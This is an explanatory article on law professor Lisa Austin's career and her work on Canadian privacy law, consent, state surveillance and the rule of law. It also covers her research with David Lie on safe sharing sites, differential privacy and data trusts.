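# Lisa Austin: career and work on privacy, technology and data governance

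## Education, appointments and the law she works on

Lisa M. Austin is a professor in the University of Toronto's Faculty of Law, where she holds the Chair in Law and Technology. She writes on privacy, property and legal theory. Much of that work centres on the rule of law, the ideal that those with power exercise it under law and not arbitrarily. She is best known for her writing on privacy, which Canadian courts, including the Supreme Court, have cited. She criticises privacy law's reliance on individual consent and treats privacy as a question of power. More recently she has argued for moving past privacy law to "data governance", a term she uses for both how institutions govern data about people and how they use data to govern people.

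### Training and early work

Austin earned a combined arts and science degree from McMaster University in 1994, then an MA in 1995 and a law degree in 1998, both from the University of Toronto. Her faculty profile, the University of Toronto's *Lisa Austin*, lists the law degree as an LLM, normally a master's for people who already have a first degree in law, but the profile lists no earlier law degree. She clerked for Justice Frank Iacobucci of the Supreme Court of Canada in 1998–99, then returned to Toronto for a doctorate in philosophy, working on the philosophy of technology. According to the Privacy Project's *Lisa Austin* (2005), a biography from a study of websites' compliance with Canadian privacy law, she was already an assistant professor of law in January 2005, while still working on the doctorate. She completed it that year and joined the Ontario bar in 2006.

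By then she had been publishing on privacy for several years. The list of her writings in the University of Toronto's *Works Published* starts in 2001, with a chapter on the effect of Canada's anti-terrorism bill on privacy and an article with Trudo Lemmens on regulating genetic information. "Privacy and the Question of Technology" followed in 2003. In 2006 she published two articles on the federal privacy law for companies, and in 2007 one on the constitutional limits on state searches. She was therefore already writing about both subjects of her later privacy work, which deals with companies and with police and intelligence agencies.

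Austin has also worked on property and private law. She and Dennis Klimchuk edited *Private Law and the Rule of Law*, a collection about whether the rule of law, which most people treat as a doctrine about government, also applies to the law between private parties. That question is closely related to her privacy work, since companies hold a great deal of power over the people whose data they keep.

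She has also done practical policy work. With Frédéric Pelletier she wrote a model policy on access to court records, where the openness of the courts conflicts with the privacy of the people named in the files, especially when the files are electronic. The Canadian Judicial Council approved the policy in September 2005, and the Supreme Court based its own policy on it in 2009. That year she worked on a brief to Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner (IPC) about background checks on prospective jurors. In 2012 she was co-counsel for the David Asper Centre for Constitutional Rights when it intervened at the Supreme Court in *Davey*, a case on the same practice. She testified twice before a parliamentary committee in 2016, once on the privacy law that binds federal departments and once on information sharing for national security. Later she sat on an expert panel on sharing health data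 and, according to the IPC, on the commissioner's advisory council.

The University of Toronto recognised this outside work in 2017 with one of its first seven President's Impact Awards. Goel (2018) explained in *2017 Recipients of the President's Impact Awards (PDAD&C #63)* that the award goes to faculty whose research has had significant effects beyond academia or their own field. It pays $10,000 a year for five years toward further research. In an interview for the University of Toronto's *U of T honours seven researchers whose impact reaches beyond academia*, Austin said she tends to find her research problems by talking to people outside the university about what worries them and why the law has trouble helping. She said she studies what changes for privacy in the move from an analog world to a digital one, including how people can see enough of the digital world to understand it.

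### The IT3 Lab

Austin worked with David Lie, a computer security researcher in the University of Toronto's engineering faculty, on a tool that compared the behaviour of smartphone apps with their privacy policies. They later founded the Information Technology, Transparency and Transformation (IT3) Lab, which the university introduced in October 2018.

The lab's founders started from what they called a transparency gap, in which people are becoming more transparent to corporations and governments while the technology that makes them so is becoming more opaque. That autumn, Austin explained the idea in a joint talk with Lie, transcribed in the University of Toronto's *Fall Alumni Networking Lecture & Reception 2018* (2018). She said this opacity affects developers as well as ordinary users, because an app's maker may not know what the advertising code inside it collects. The lab therefore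 aimed to provide transparency for individuals, businesses, and the parts of government that regulate, audit or police.

As an example of why regulators need help, Austin pointed out that Canadian privacy regulators mostly had people investigate individual complaints, which could never keep up with the thousands of new apps arriving every day. She wanted automated tools to flag likely problems so that a regulator with few staff could decide where to look first.

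Austin called the collaboration with engineers a "two-way street", in which people with different professional tools look at a shared problem and find solutions that neither side would have reached alone. Lawyers who heard about it tended to assume instead that she would tell the engineers which values to build into their products. By the time of the talk, she held a cross-appointment in electrical and computer engineering and the Chair in Law and Technology. The lab was a three-year project, and Toronto's law faculty now refers to it in the past tense.

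### The Schwartz Reisman Institute and Harvard

Austin's next base was the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society (SRI), a larger University of Toronto research centre that began with a $100 million gift from Gerald Schwartz and Heather Reisman, as Lie noted in *David Lie appointed to the Schwartz Reisman Research Leadership Team*. Its first director was Gillian Hadfield, a law professor. The institute brings together computer scientists, social scientists and humanities scholars to study how powerful technologies affect society, and it aims to produce usable results as well as papers. When it announced its first research leads, it spoke of providing technical, regulatory and governance tools to keep AI and related technologies responsible and inclusive.

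The University of Toronto (2020) announced those first eight research leads on 26 March 2020. They included Austin and Lie, who now directs the institute. The rest came from computer science, philosophy and political science. Austin was still a research lead when she and Hadfield responded to an Ontario government discussion paper on privacy in the private sector. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Improving private sector privacy for Ontarians*, they advised, among other things, rethinking existing legal models, because data now move through systems too complex and opaque for those models. Austin later became an associate director.

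Austin is no longer an associate director of the Schwartz Reisman Institute (SRI), although her outdated faculty profile still gave her that title in March 2026. The institute's fall 2023 announcement, *SRI leadership team welcomes Beth Coleman, Kelly Lyons, and Anna Su*, describes her as the "outgoing Associate Director", moving to faculty affiliate status to concentrate on a residency at Harvard. Her Harvard profile, as of January 2026, said she "recently served" in the post. The institute's leadership page, *Who We Are*, did not include her in April 2026. The most recent listing, *Our Community* in November 2026, had her among the faculty affiliates and not among the research leads.

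The Harvard post was at the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, which studies the internet and its regulation. In 2023–24 Austin was a visiting scholar at its Institute for Rebooting Social Media, a three-year programme that looked for alternatives to the way social media then worked. She was one of seven visiting faculty members that year. According to the Center's *Announcing the Institute for Rebooting Social Media's 2023-24 Visiting Scholars* (2023), they were to spend part of the academic year at Harvard Law School. She worked there on the public's right to information held by private companies, and a workshop on platforms followed in May 2024.

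### Canadian privacy law for companies

Canadian law has separate rules for companies' use of customer data and for police searches, and Austin writes about both. The rules for companies come mainly from the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), Canada's federal privacy law for the private sector since 2001. The Canadian Privacy Law Blog's *Canada's New Children's Privacy Code* (2026) lists PIPEDA's main principles as consent, appropriate purposes, limits on collection, safeguards, access to personal information, and accountability.

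These are a Canadian version of the fair information practices, the principles behind most data protection law around the world. A company must decide why it wants some information, tell the person, and get their consent. It must then collect no more than that purpose requires and use the information only for that purpose. While it holds the information, it must keep it secure and let the person see it on request. The principles forbid few uses of data outright. They mostly regulate how a company goes about using it, and they rely heavily on consent, which is why Austin's 2006 articles criticized consent first.

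The federal Privacy Commissioner investigates complaints under PIPEDA and publishes guidance on it, such as a children's privacy code in October 2026. The guidance can be persuasive, and companies can use it to learn what to expect in an investigation, but it lacks the force of legislation. The courts ultimately decide what the act requires.

All of this applies only to personal information, meaning information about an identifiable individual. A record can meet that definition without a name, because a birth date, a postal code and a list of purchases may be enough to single someone out. In *Gordon v. Canada* (2008), a case about access to government records, the Federal Court asked whether there was a serious possibility that someone could identify the person from the information, alone or in combination with other available information. The Privacy Commissioner uses the same test for companies.

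Suppose a grocery chain wants to predict which customers will develop diabetes, using loyalty-card records that tie each purchase to a name, an address and a card number. PIPEDA applies, so the chain needs an appropriate purpose and its customers' consent, and a customer can ask to see what it holds about her. Now suppose the chain removes the names, addresses and card numbers, keeps only the neighbourhood, turns birth dates into ten-year age bands, and drops unusual purchases until there is no serious possibility of identifying anyone. The remaining data is de-identified and, in this case, no longer personal information. The chain can sell it to an insurer without asking anyone, and PIPEDA gives the customers no say in what the insurer does with it. If the insurer raises prices in a neighbourhood where people buy a lot of sugar, the customers there pay more even though the data doesn't identify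 them.

The line also depends on de-identification working, and often it does not. Removing names is easy, but it is very difficult to make a large set of individual records safe against someone who can match them with other data, as Austin told the alumni audience in 2018, citing the re-identification of records from AOL, Netflix and an Australian health dataset. Many methods that lower the risk also make the data less accurate, and so less useful if it was shared to let others do research or build something new.

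The same worry came up when Parliament considered Bill C-27, an earlier reform that never became law. Nicolas Papernot, a Toronto computer engineer, told a committee that the bill gave companies the wrong incentives for adopting privacy-preserving data analysis, and criticised its reliance on de-identification. Papernot said the arguments came from discussions with Austin, Lie and another colleague, Aleksandar Nikolov, according to the testimony on openparliament.ca.

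The federal government introduced a newer bill, C-36, on 15 June 2026. It would repeal PIPEDA's privacy rules for companies and replace them with a Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act, as Gittens, Promislow and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bill C-36 and Canadian Privacy Reform*. The bill would recognise privacy as a fundamental right and set higher standards for children's data, according to CP24's *Ottawa introduces privacy bill covering children's data, right to request deletion* (2026). Penalties would be much heavier, up to 3% of a company's global revenue, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*. The bill was still before Parliament in September 2026, and PIPEDA remained in force in late October.

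### Section 8 of the Charter

PIPEDA binds companies. The main limit on the state is section 8 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, the part of the constitution that protects individual rights. Section 8 gives everyone the right to be secure against unreasonable search or seizure. The courts have read it as protecting a reasonable expectation of privacy since *Hunter v. Southam*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision that Austin and Andrea Slane revisited in a 2023 article.

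Austin explained the test to the engineers in 2018. If a court finds that someone had a reasonable expectation of privacy in something, the constitution protects it. The police then usually need a warrant on "reasonable and probable grounds", which she described as a high probability that the search will turn up evidence of an offence. The content of an email is clearly protected, but there is disagreement about metadata, which is information about a communication such as who contacted whom and when. The federal government argued that some metadata is less private than content, so a warrant for it should require only suspicion that the data would assist an investigation. Austin thought the Canadian debate had been stuck for about 15 years because people sorted information into categories and ranked them by how private they were.

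Both bodies of law can apply to data held by a company. A phone company collects its customers' call records under PIPEDA, and a police request for those records raises a question under section 8. Austin wrote about information held by third parties in a 2004 comment on the Supreme Court's decision in *R. v. Tessling*. She returned to the subject in 2016 with "Technological Tattletales and Constitutional Black Holes", which discusses the companies that carry people's communications and whether constitutional constraints apply to them.

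## Consent, power and the rule of law in her theory of privacy

Austin came to the law of consent from the philosophy of technology, the field of her doctorate. She published "Privacy and the Question of Technology" in 2003 and returned to the subject in *Reviewing PIPEDA* (Austin, 2006), an article written ahead of Parliament's scheduled review of that law. There she drew on the philosopher Langdon Winner's argument that early choices about a technology work much like legislation, because equipment, investment and habit soon make them hard to reverse. Austin wanted to know whether PIPEDA affected how companies built their systems or only what they did with them afterwards. By the time a company asks its customers for consent, it has usually made most of its design choices.

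### The case against consent

Many theorists define privacy as control over personal information, and PIPEDA gives people that control mainly by requiring companies to get their consent. Austin set out her objections to this approach in "Is Consent the Foundation of Fair Information Practices?" (2006) and summarised them in *Reviewing PIPEDA*.

Austin begins by arguing that privacy can't be defined as control over personal information, because control is neither enough for privacy nor necessary for it. Someone who uses full control over her information to publish everything still has plenty of control but very little privacy. And if a company decides to collect less about its customers, they gain privacy without gaining control. Austin adds that people can choose different levels of privacy, which only makes sense if privacy is different from the choice itself.

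Even if privacy is defined as control over personal information, a legislator still has to decide when people should have a legal right to that control. A building contractor, for example, has no right to stop customers from telling each other how good his work is, although that is information about him. To explain why not, the legislator needs an account of why privacy matters and of what other people may legitimately want to know, and the idea of control provides neither.

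Austin also worries that the choices people are offered may be poor ones. If a service is open only to people who agree to a credit check, a customer must consent or go without. A company may also charge more for a plan with better privacy. The higher price looks reasonable if the plan costs more to run, but it may cost more only because the company built its systems without thinking about privacy.

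Austin also thought the consent rule was distorting Canadian law. PIPEDA requires consent so broadly that officials looked for ways around it when they found it unreasonable in a particular case. George Radwanski, then Privacy Commissioner, decided that a doctor's prescribing patterns were a "work product" and so not personal information about the doctor. Drug companies use those patterns to aim their marketing at individual doctors. Austin thought Radwanski was really weighing competing interests, which the statutory definition of personal information does not allow. Because PIPEDA's obligations apply all together or not at all, his decision removed the doctors' other protections along with consent, including the openness rule that could have exposed the marketing.

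Her remedy in 2006 was to make more use of implied consent. If a customer agrees to a transaction and knows what the company will do with her information, the law should treat her as consenting to it, provided that the company's practices are reasonable. Companies would still need explicit consent for some sensitive information and for separate uses such as later marketing. To judge reasonableness she pointed to four questions that the Commissioner's office already used in some cases:

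- Is the measure necessary to meet a specific need?
- Is it likely to work?
- Is the loss of privacy proportionate to the benefit?
- Is there a less invasive way to get the same result?

She warned that without a serious account of why privacy matters, this test would become a way of approving whatever businesses wanted. By 2014 she believed this had happened. According to *World Without Privacy 4* (2014), a blog's notes on a talk she gave that year, she discussed several years of the Commissioner's findings about consent. She said that in every example a reasonable purpose had come to mean a reasonable business purpose, and that the Commissioner then found the customer had impliedly consented, so the consent requirement had no separate effect. Her view had changed since 2006, when she called the office's use of reasonableness to find implied consent promising.

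The talk presented *Enough About Me* (Austin, 2014), her best-known essay on the subject. The essay criticizes what the legal scholar Daniel Solove calls "privacy self-management", the model in which each person decides what to share. Austin agrees with the usual complaint that nobody reads privacy policies, but she thinks the model has a deeper problem. Its main attraction is that legislators don't have to define what is private, because the law covers all personal information and leaves individuals to decide what to share. She argues that the model cannot keep this advantage once it is written into legislation.

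According to *World Without Privacy 4*, Austin gave two reasons why the law of consent stops following the individual's own preferences. First, businesses and police have interests of their own, and whoever balances those against the individual's interests will use an objective standard. Second, companies need to know what kind of consent to get, so regulators sort information by sensitivity, requiring an opt-in for very private matters and accepting implied consent for the rest. The law then returns to an older idea of privacy as the secrecy of intimate facts, or to whatever people currently expect.

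Her main example was a complaint about Facebook. Canadian regulators had treated targeted marketing by retailers as a secondary use that needed separate consent. The Commissioner declined to apply this rule to Facebook's advertising because advertising paid for the service. The Commissioner also refused to require stricter default settings, partly because people join Facebook to share information and its users found the defaults reasonable. Austin objected that users had formed their expectations inside a service Facebook had designed around its business model, so the Commissioner was judging Facebook by a norm that Facebook had helped to create.

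When someone at the talk suggested that a defender of consent would simply abolish implied consent, Austin asked what a person gives up when she consents to give up privacy, if privacy is consent. Her point was that there must be some idea of privacy independent of consent. This is a good argument against defining privacy as consent, but a weaker one against consent as a legal rule. Property isn't the same thing as consent either, yet taking someone's bicycle without her consent is still theft. Austin's evidence about how regulators behaved is the stronger part of her case.

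### Control, harm and power

Austin's alternative starts from trespass. A landowner can sue a trespasser without proving injury, and much of property law has little to do with injury. It gives people powers they would otherwise lack, such as the power to leave a house to someone in a will. Austin suggested thinking about privacy in the same way, by asking what privacy norms enable people to do and what legal structure would support that.

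Suppose a woman messages friends on a social network about leaving her husband. No employee reads the messages, but the company's software infers that a divorce is likely and shows her advertisements for lawyers and small flats.

Someone who thinks of privacy as control would check whether the user agreed to the targeting. If the terms explained it and she could have turned it off, they would consider her privacy intact. Someone who thinks of privacy as protection from harm would look for an injury. There may be one if her husband sees the screen. If he doesn't, it is hard to name any, and vague discomfort won't count for much against the revenue that pays for the service. Austin thinks privacy usually loses when it is weighed against other interests in this way, because its harms are diffuse and the competing interests are pressing.

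On the power view, the problem is that the company hosts the conversation, can learn from it, and decides what to do with what it learns, all without answering to the woman. This is a problem even if she clicked "agree" and nothing bad came of it. Austin suggested a duty of tact as a remedy. People who overhear something private often pretend they didn't, and the law could require a company to do something similar, whatever its users have consented to. She compared such duties to the rules that make builders provide wheelchair access, and spoke of a "building code for privacy".

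The weakness of Austin's proposal is that tact is vague. Perhaps the company should ignore signs of a divorce, but it is less clear whether it should also ignore signs that someone likes gardening. A consent rule at least makes clear who decides, whereas her proposal would leave the decision to a regulator or a court, and her own account of Canadian regulators gives some reason to doubt that they would decide well.

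Her objection to harm is also stronger against some theories than others. The legal scholar Ignacio Cofone shares her doubts about consent and would replace it with liability for privacy harms. *Autonomy v Autonomy in Information* (2024) explains that Cofone treats exploitation of people's information as a systemic harm as well as an individual one. The divorce advertisements might well count as harm in that broader sense, so Cofone and Austin disagree less than her title suggests.

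The control view may rest on a partial reading of its main source. Writers usually credit it to Alan Westin's *Privacy and Freedom* (1967), as Austin herself did in 2006. She returned to Westin's full account in *Re-Reading Westin* (2019). Westin described four states of privacy: solitude, intimacy, anonymity and reserve. People move between wanting to take part in social life and wanting to withdraw into one of these states. Austin notes that social norms, the physical environment and other people's curiosity all affect how they manage this. The woman in the example needs intimacy, which depends on friends who keep confidences and on a setting where nobody is recording. She could keep formal control over every disclosure and still lose that setting. Austin worries that a law focused on individual control would miss this more general erosion of privacy.

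### The defence of consent

Consumer and civil liberties groups made the opposite case in 2023, when the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology heard evidence on Bill C-27. The bill would have let companies use personal information for various business activities without people's knowledge or consent. Daniel Konikoff of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association called the exceptions "an affront to meaningful consent, and so to people's right to privacy". Matthew Hatfield of OpenMedia, an internet advocacy group, wanted them removed. John Lawford of the Public Interest Advocacy Centre (PIAC) said that businesses would be able to assume consent while consumers had to prove abuse. One witness said that industry was using "consent fatigue", the idea that people are tired of being asked, to pare consent down, and that it would be better to find easier ways for people to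 manage their preferences.

PIAC has argued elsewhere that online businesses can obtain consent but too often settle for a hollow, contractual kind. Austin can answer part of this argument. Better consent tools wouldn't change the business model that produced the options, or give a regulator a way to decide which interests matter when a company claims a competing need. One committee member came close to her position, calling consent "a bit overrated" given the imbalance of power, and suggested setting the terms by law, as happens with landlords and tenants.

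But her argument does not support removing consent without replacing it. If regulators read "reasonable" as "reasonable for business", a company freed from consent faces even less constraint than before. Someone could accept her whole theory and still oppose Bill C-27's exceptions to consent. In *Who decides?*, Austin identified two new types of exception to consent as notable changes in Bill C-11, an earlier attempt at reform.

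### Property and private law

Trespass also connects her privacy work to her writing on property. Courts decided the early search and seizure cases as trespass cases, and the standard history is that the law first protected property and later came to protect privacy. Austin reads those cases as mainly about arbitrary power. Ordinary people may not enter someone else's house uninvited, so an official who does so needs special authority. In *Private Law and the Rule of Law* (2014), Austin and her co-editor, the philosopher Klimchuk, applied the same concern to private parties. They count among the rule of law's core ideas that law cannot authorise arbitrary power and that people must be able to use law to guide their actions. A standard contract that nobody reads, and that a company can change at will, fits poorly with both ideas. The comparison with the state is less convincing where customers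 can easily leave, but leaving is often difficult when all their friends use the same service.

### "Lawful illegality"

Subscriber information, the name and address behind an internet account, involves both consent and state surveillance. Police investigating child sexual abuse material often had an internet address and wanted the customer's name, and several Canadian courts let them get it from the provider without a warrant. In her 2014 talk, Austin criticised two steps in those judgments. The courts treated the fact that PIPEDA allowed companies to make such disclosures as a reason for customers to expect less privacy from the state. They also relied on clauses buried in service contracts, which meant that a company's standard terms reduced its customers' constitutional protection.

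The Supreme Court ended much of this in June 2014, when it held in *R. v. Spencer* that the Charter protects anonymity as an aspect of privacy and that police need a warrant for subscriber information even when the provider is willing to hand it over. In *Lawful Illegality*, Austin (2015) thought the ruling's reach was unclear, especially for bulk collection in which most people stay anonymous. The ruling fits her criticism, but that isn't evidence that she influenced it. The Supreme Court has cited her, but the University of Toronto Faculty of Law's list of her publications doesn't identify the judgments.

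Austin uses the term "lawful illegality" for surveillance that is lawful on paper but escapes the accountability that the rule of law requires. She saw this in the documents that Edward Snowden leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA), and she argues that secrecy, complexity and national borders make it possible. When people learn about a surveillance programme, they tend to say that it must be illegal, and the government replies that everything it does is lawful. Austin assumes that the agencies say this in good faith.

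Her clearest example of secrecy is the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), Canada's electronic intelligence agency. CSE said its collection of metadata was lawful and pointed to an independent commissioner who reviewed its work, but it kept its legal interpretation secret. In 2005–06 the commissioner, Antonio Lamer, reported that he had assessed lawfulness using the Department of Justice's interpretation, even though his own counsel disagreed with the department about key provisions. As Austin put it, oversight of this kind confirms only that an agency is following its own reading of the law. The people under surveillance can't challenge that reading because they don't know about the surveillance.

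Complexity makes public debate less useful. Bill C-30, which the government shelved in 2013, would have given police and Canada's security service access to subscriber information without a warrant. The public debated it as a crime-fighting measure. Austin noted that the Communications Security Establishment could assist both the police and the security service, and that the government knew by May 2012 that metadata could help to track people in real time. She inferred from the timing that the government could conceivably have known the bill would enable such tracking.

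Canadians can also lose legal protection when their data crosses the border. A Canadian's Gmail messages may sit on American servers, where US law allows the NSA to collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants and the US constitution offers them no protection. Canadian officials had also argued that they could ask an allied agency to do abroad what they would need a warrant to do in Canada. Austin said it was uncertain whether they had fully used this power.

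These examples explain why Austin doesn't rely on privacy rights alone. Section 8's focus on types of information poorly suits modern surveillance, which gets its power from combining and analysing large amounts of data, much of it dull on its own. A privacy right also does little for someone whom the relevant constitution doesn't cover. A rule-of-law analysis instead examines who holds the power, who interprets its limits, and who can contest that interpretation. She also thought the debate about emergency powers after 11 September 2001 was a poor guide, since mass surveillance is planned and systematic. Her remedies are less developed than her diagnosis. She wanted an objective body, such as a court, to have the final say on what the law means, and thought some kind of international treaty was probably necessary.

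Austin pursued the question of borders in "Seeing Through the Cloud" (May 2015), a report she wrote with Heidi Bohaker, Andrew Clement and Stephanie Perrin, with funding from the federal Privacy Commissioner's office. It argues that national jurisdiction and the location of data, servers and networks still matter, even in a connected world. The project received the University of Toronto Faculty Association's first Academic Citizenship Award.

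### Companies as intermediaries

Much of this surveillance depends on companies that already hold the data. Austin (2016), in *Technological Tattletales and Constitutional Black Holes*, noted that the Canadian provider Rogers alone received 113,655 requests for information in 2014. Police have always asked neighbours and acquaintances for help without a warrant, so asking Rogers might seem no different.

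Austin gives several reasons why asking a company for someone's records differs from questioning their neighbours. What a community knows about someone is scattered among many people, who forget things and may not want to talk, so collecting it takes time and effort. A company may hold years of exact records in one place. Anyone may question a neighbour, as the police do, but Canadian law would forbid the company to give a customer's records to a curious neighbour. People also decide for themselves whether to cooperate, and if the police lose a community's trust, its members stop helping. This limits what the police can do, but the limit largely disappears once they can go to the company instead.

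Austin admits that citizens' discretion can itself be a problem for the rule of law and that the article offers no clear solution. She seems right to me on the narrower point that a rule which left police power in check when information was scattered can leave it much less constrained when one company holds everything.

In *Submissions to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada*, Austin, Milne and Ryan (2016) proposed a remedy for part of the problem. They recommended that reviews of companies' disclosures to police and security agencies reflect the protection of section 8, and not only test whether the disclosures were reasonable or necessary. They also wanted the Commissioner to be more proactive, and thought neither change needed new legislation.

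### Bill C-51

Bill C-51, the 2015 anti-terrorism bill, raised the same problem inside government. Among other things, it created the Security of Canada Information Sharing Act. *How C-51 undermines privacy*, a newspaper commentary published that March by Austin, Goold and colleagues (2015), argued that the government was wrong to present this as a measure for targeted surveillance. Any federal institution could pass information to 17 others if it was "relevant" to their national security responsibilities, even if nobody suspected the person concerned of anything. The commentary pointed out that the United States had used a similar relevance test to justify collecting records of all domestic phone calls. The comparison shows what such wording can permit, but it is not evidence of how Canadian agencies would use it.

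The government replied that the Privacy Act, which governs federal departments, would still apply. Austin and colleagues called this "smoke and mirrors", because the Privacy Act lets departments disclose information whenever another statute authorises it, as the new act did. They also rejected the suggestion that information stops being private once the government has it, since the Supreme Court had repeatedly held otherwise.

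Daniel Therrien, the Privacy Commissioner, had similar concerns. He warned that departments could share information about ordinary Canadians not suspected of terrorism (IAPP, *Evaluating the Security of Canada Information Sharing Act*). The bill nevertheless became law on 18 June 2015 (CCLA, *Understanding Bill C-51*). Austin's 2016 testimony to Parliament dealt with reform of these two statutes. Parliament later revised the 2015 legislation through Bill C-59. *Reviewing Bill C-59, An Act Respecting National Security Matters 2017* (Nesbitt, 2020) compares the two.

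## Research with David Lie on data sharing, data trusts and privacy policies

David Lie, who founded the IT3 Lab with Austin, is known for research that led to modern trusted execution processors, which isolate a computation so that other software on the machine can't read or tamper with it. Besides his engineering post, he holds cross-appointments in computer science and law, and on 1 July 2024 he began a four-year term as director of the Schwartz Reisman Institute (SRI), according to the University of Toronto's *AI safety, cybersecurity experts take on key roles at Schwartz Reisman Institute*. Austin was due to rejoin him there as an associate director for 2024–25, after her year at Harvard, according to SRI's *David Lie appointed Director of SRI* (2024).

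Austin and Lie's joint work addresses two practical weaknesses in privacy law. Companies can often escape the law by removing names from their data, and regulators often can't see what companies do with data.

### Sidewalk Toronto and the trouble with open data

In 2017 Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, won a bid to redevelop Quayside, a 12-acre district on Toronto's waterfront. It planned a "smart city" in which cameras and sensors would collect data on everything from traffic to energy use in private homes, according to National Magazine's *Designing data trusts*. Because it could not ask every passing pedestrian for consent, the company proposed to de-identify the data at the point of collection, which would take it outside privacy law, and then make it "open by default", so that anyone could use it.

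Much of the public's unease had little to do with individual privacy. *Safe Sharing Sites* (Austin and Lie, 2019) lists worries about data monopolies, public control of data collected through public infrastructure, and who would benefit from the resulting intellectual property. People also worried about surveillance of whole groups and whether the data would be used fairly. Yet many wanted the data shared widely for innovation in the public interest. Open data would help with that and would weaken a monopoly, but it would also give up control over how the data was used.

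K-anonymity, a common method of de-identification, protects people but reduces accuracy. It requires every person in a dataset to share their listed characteristics with at least k − 1 others. If only one row describes a 28-year-old woman with a broken leg, someone who knows her can find it. With k = 3, there must be at least three such rows, so the publisher has to delete some information or make it vaguer, for example by replacing her age with "20–29". Researchers can then no longer study anything that affects fewer than k people, and more detail is lost with each extra column.

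Differential privacy is a more exact approach. It adds random noise to limit how much any one person's data can affect a published result. Formally, a randomised method M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy and more noise.

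Suppose a company publishes how many of its staff have diabetes. On Monday the count is 17. On Tuesday Maria leaves, nobody else joins or leaves, and the new count is 16. Neither count names anyone, but a colleague who knows that Maria left can work out that she has diabetes.

Suppose the company adds a random whole number to each count before publishing it. It adds 0 with probability 1/3, +1 or −1 with probability 1/6 each, +2 or −2 with probability 1/12 each, and so on, halving each time. Monday's published count is 18. Even if the colleague knows that Tuesday's true count was 16, Monday's true count could have been 17, if Maria has diabetes, or 16, if she doesn't. The company would have had to add 1 to the 17, which has probability 1/6, or 2 to the 16, which has probability 1/12. A published count of 18 is therefore twice as likely if Maria has diabetes, and no published count could be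 more than twice as likely under one answer as under the other. A colleague who had put the chance at 10% would now put it at about 18%, instead of being certain. In the notation above, e^ε is 2.

Staff who appear in both counts get less protection, because the two results together could favour one answer by up to four to one. To bring that back to two to one, the company would have to add more noise to each count. This is a serious problem for open data because, as Austin and Lie point out, someone who doesn't know how many questions people will ask must add a lot of noise at the start, which makes every answer less accurate.

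### How a safe sharing site would work

Austin and Lie propose to let organisations ask questions of data without ever receiving it. Suppose a transit agency holds fare-card records, and a university wants to know which neighbourhoods depend most on night buses. An independent body would run the safe sharing site, and the process would go roughly like this:

1. The agency enters in a registry the legal authority it claims for sharing the data. The registry also shows which jurisdiction the data falls under, who will use it and for what purpose.
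2. The agency tells the university what kinds of information the records contain, or gives it a de-identified version to practise on.
3. The university writes a program and submits it to the site.
4. The site runs the program on the raw records, with noise if the results could expose someone.
5. The university receives the results but never the records, and the site keeps a log that an auditor can check.

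Because the site knows the computation in advance, it can add only as much noise as that computation needs. The university then gets a more accurate answer with the same level of privacy.

Statistics Canada already does parts of this by letting approved researchers use detailed records in secure centres, where they become "deemed employees" bound by its confidentiality rules. But those centres handle one agency's data under one statute, whereas Austin and Lie wanted a service that any two organisations could use.

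A site independent of both sides might have avoided the objections that arose when British Columbia sued the tobacco company Philip Morris for the cost of treating smokers. The province offered the company access to its health databases through a Statistics Canada centre. Philip Morris refused, partly because Statistics Canada could vet what left the centre and the province could obtain the audit trail.

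Austin and Lie also apply the idea to online advertising, where a website may broadcast details about a visitor to many potential bidders and then lose control of that information. In a safe sharing site, each advertiser would submit a bidding program and learn only whether it had won and whether its advertisement had appeared. Similarly, when police want the records of every phone near several crime scenes, the site could compare the lists in encrypted form and reveal only the phones that appear on more than one.

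### What the site leaves to law

The technology controls who sees the raw data and what leaves the site, but most other decisions remain legal. The registry records the agency's claimed authority without certifying it, so a regulator still has to judge the claim. Each jurisdiction must decide whether people have to consent, who may see the registry, and who may audit a program that contains trade secrets. A site operator who misuses the data must also be liable.

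The insurer in the grocery-chain example could run its analysis in a safe sharing site and still raise its prices where people buy a lot of sugar. A regulator could now find out, which is a real improvement, but could act only if a law forbade the practice. Austin and Lie describe the site as infrastructure for regulation, not a substitute for it, and note that Canada has no framework for data about groups or neighbourhoods.

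It is also unclear why companies would use the site. Austin and Lie suggest that regulators could let an organisation meet some of its privacy obligations by using a certified site. That might attract a hospital, which has many such obligations. But it offers little to a company that has already de-identified its data and can sell it freely, so the law would probably have to change before such a company would take part.

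The technology also has limits. Any useful result must contain some information, and that information can expose people. Researchers have extracted details about individuals from machine learning models trained on their data, and defences against this tend to make the models less accurate. Holding several organisations' data at one site would also make any breach more serious.

Lie spoke about these limits at a 2024 Harvard workshop on access to platform data. He said that platforms are good at gathering and analysing data, and that the hard part of sharing it is removing the private information. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Information about our world* quotes him as saying that the methods regulation was pushing for were "beyond what's technologically feasible". This is partly an argument for safe sharing sites, since an organisation that never releases its records has less to remove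 from them. But the same limits apply to the sites. If a regulator demanded proof that no result could reveal anything about anyone, no useful site could provide it. Regulators would have to decide what level of risk is acceptable, because differential privacy can only measure the risk.

### The Urban Data Trust

Someone also has to decide which computations to allow. In 2018, Sidewalk Labs proposed that a "Civic Data Trust", which it later renamed the Urban Data Trust, make decisions about access. MaRS's *What exactly is a data trust?* explains that a civic data trust is an independent third party, neither government nor business, that manages the collection and use of a smart city's data. Sidewalk's version would have overseen the collection and sharing of "urban data", a new category that the company defined very broadly in 2018 as data collected in the physical environment.

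Austin and Lie saw some promise in data trusts because legislation is slow and a trust could start managing data about groups and neighbourhoods under existing private law. In their scheme, the trust would decide who could use the data, and a safe sharing site would carry out the decision.

Austin and Lie also saw legal problems. A trust holds property for someone's benefit, but the law recognises ownership of data only in limited circumstances. A trust for a purpose, such as the public interest, may also have nobody to enforce it, because it lacks the beneficiaries who can take the trustee of an ordinary trust to court. They thought solving these problems might require legislation, which would remove much of the trust's advantage in speed. They also criticised Sidewalk's plan for appearing to keep the open-data model, since even a well-run trust would face the risk of re-identification if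 it published de-identified records.

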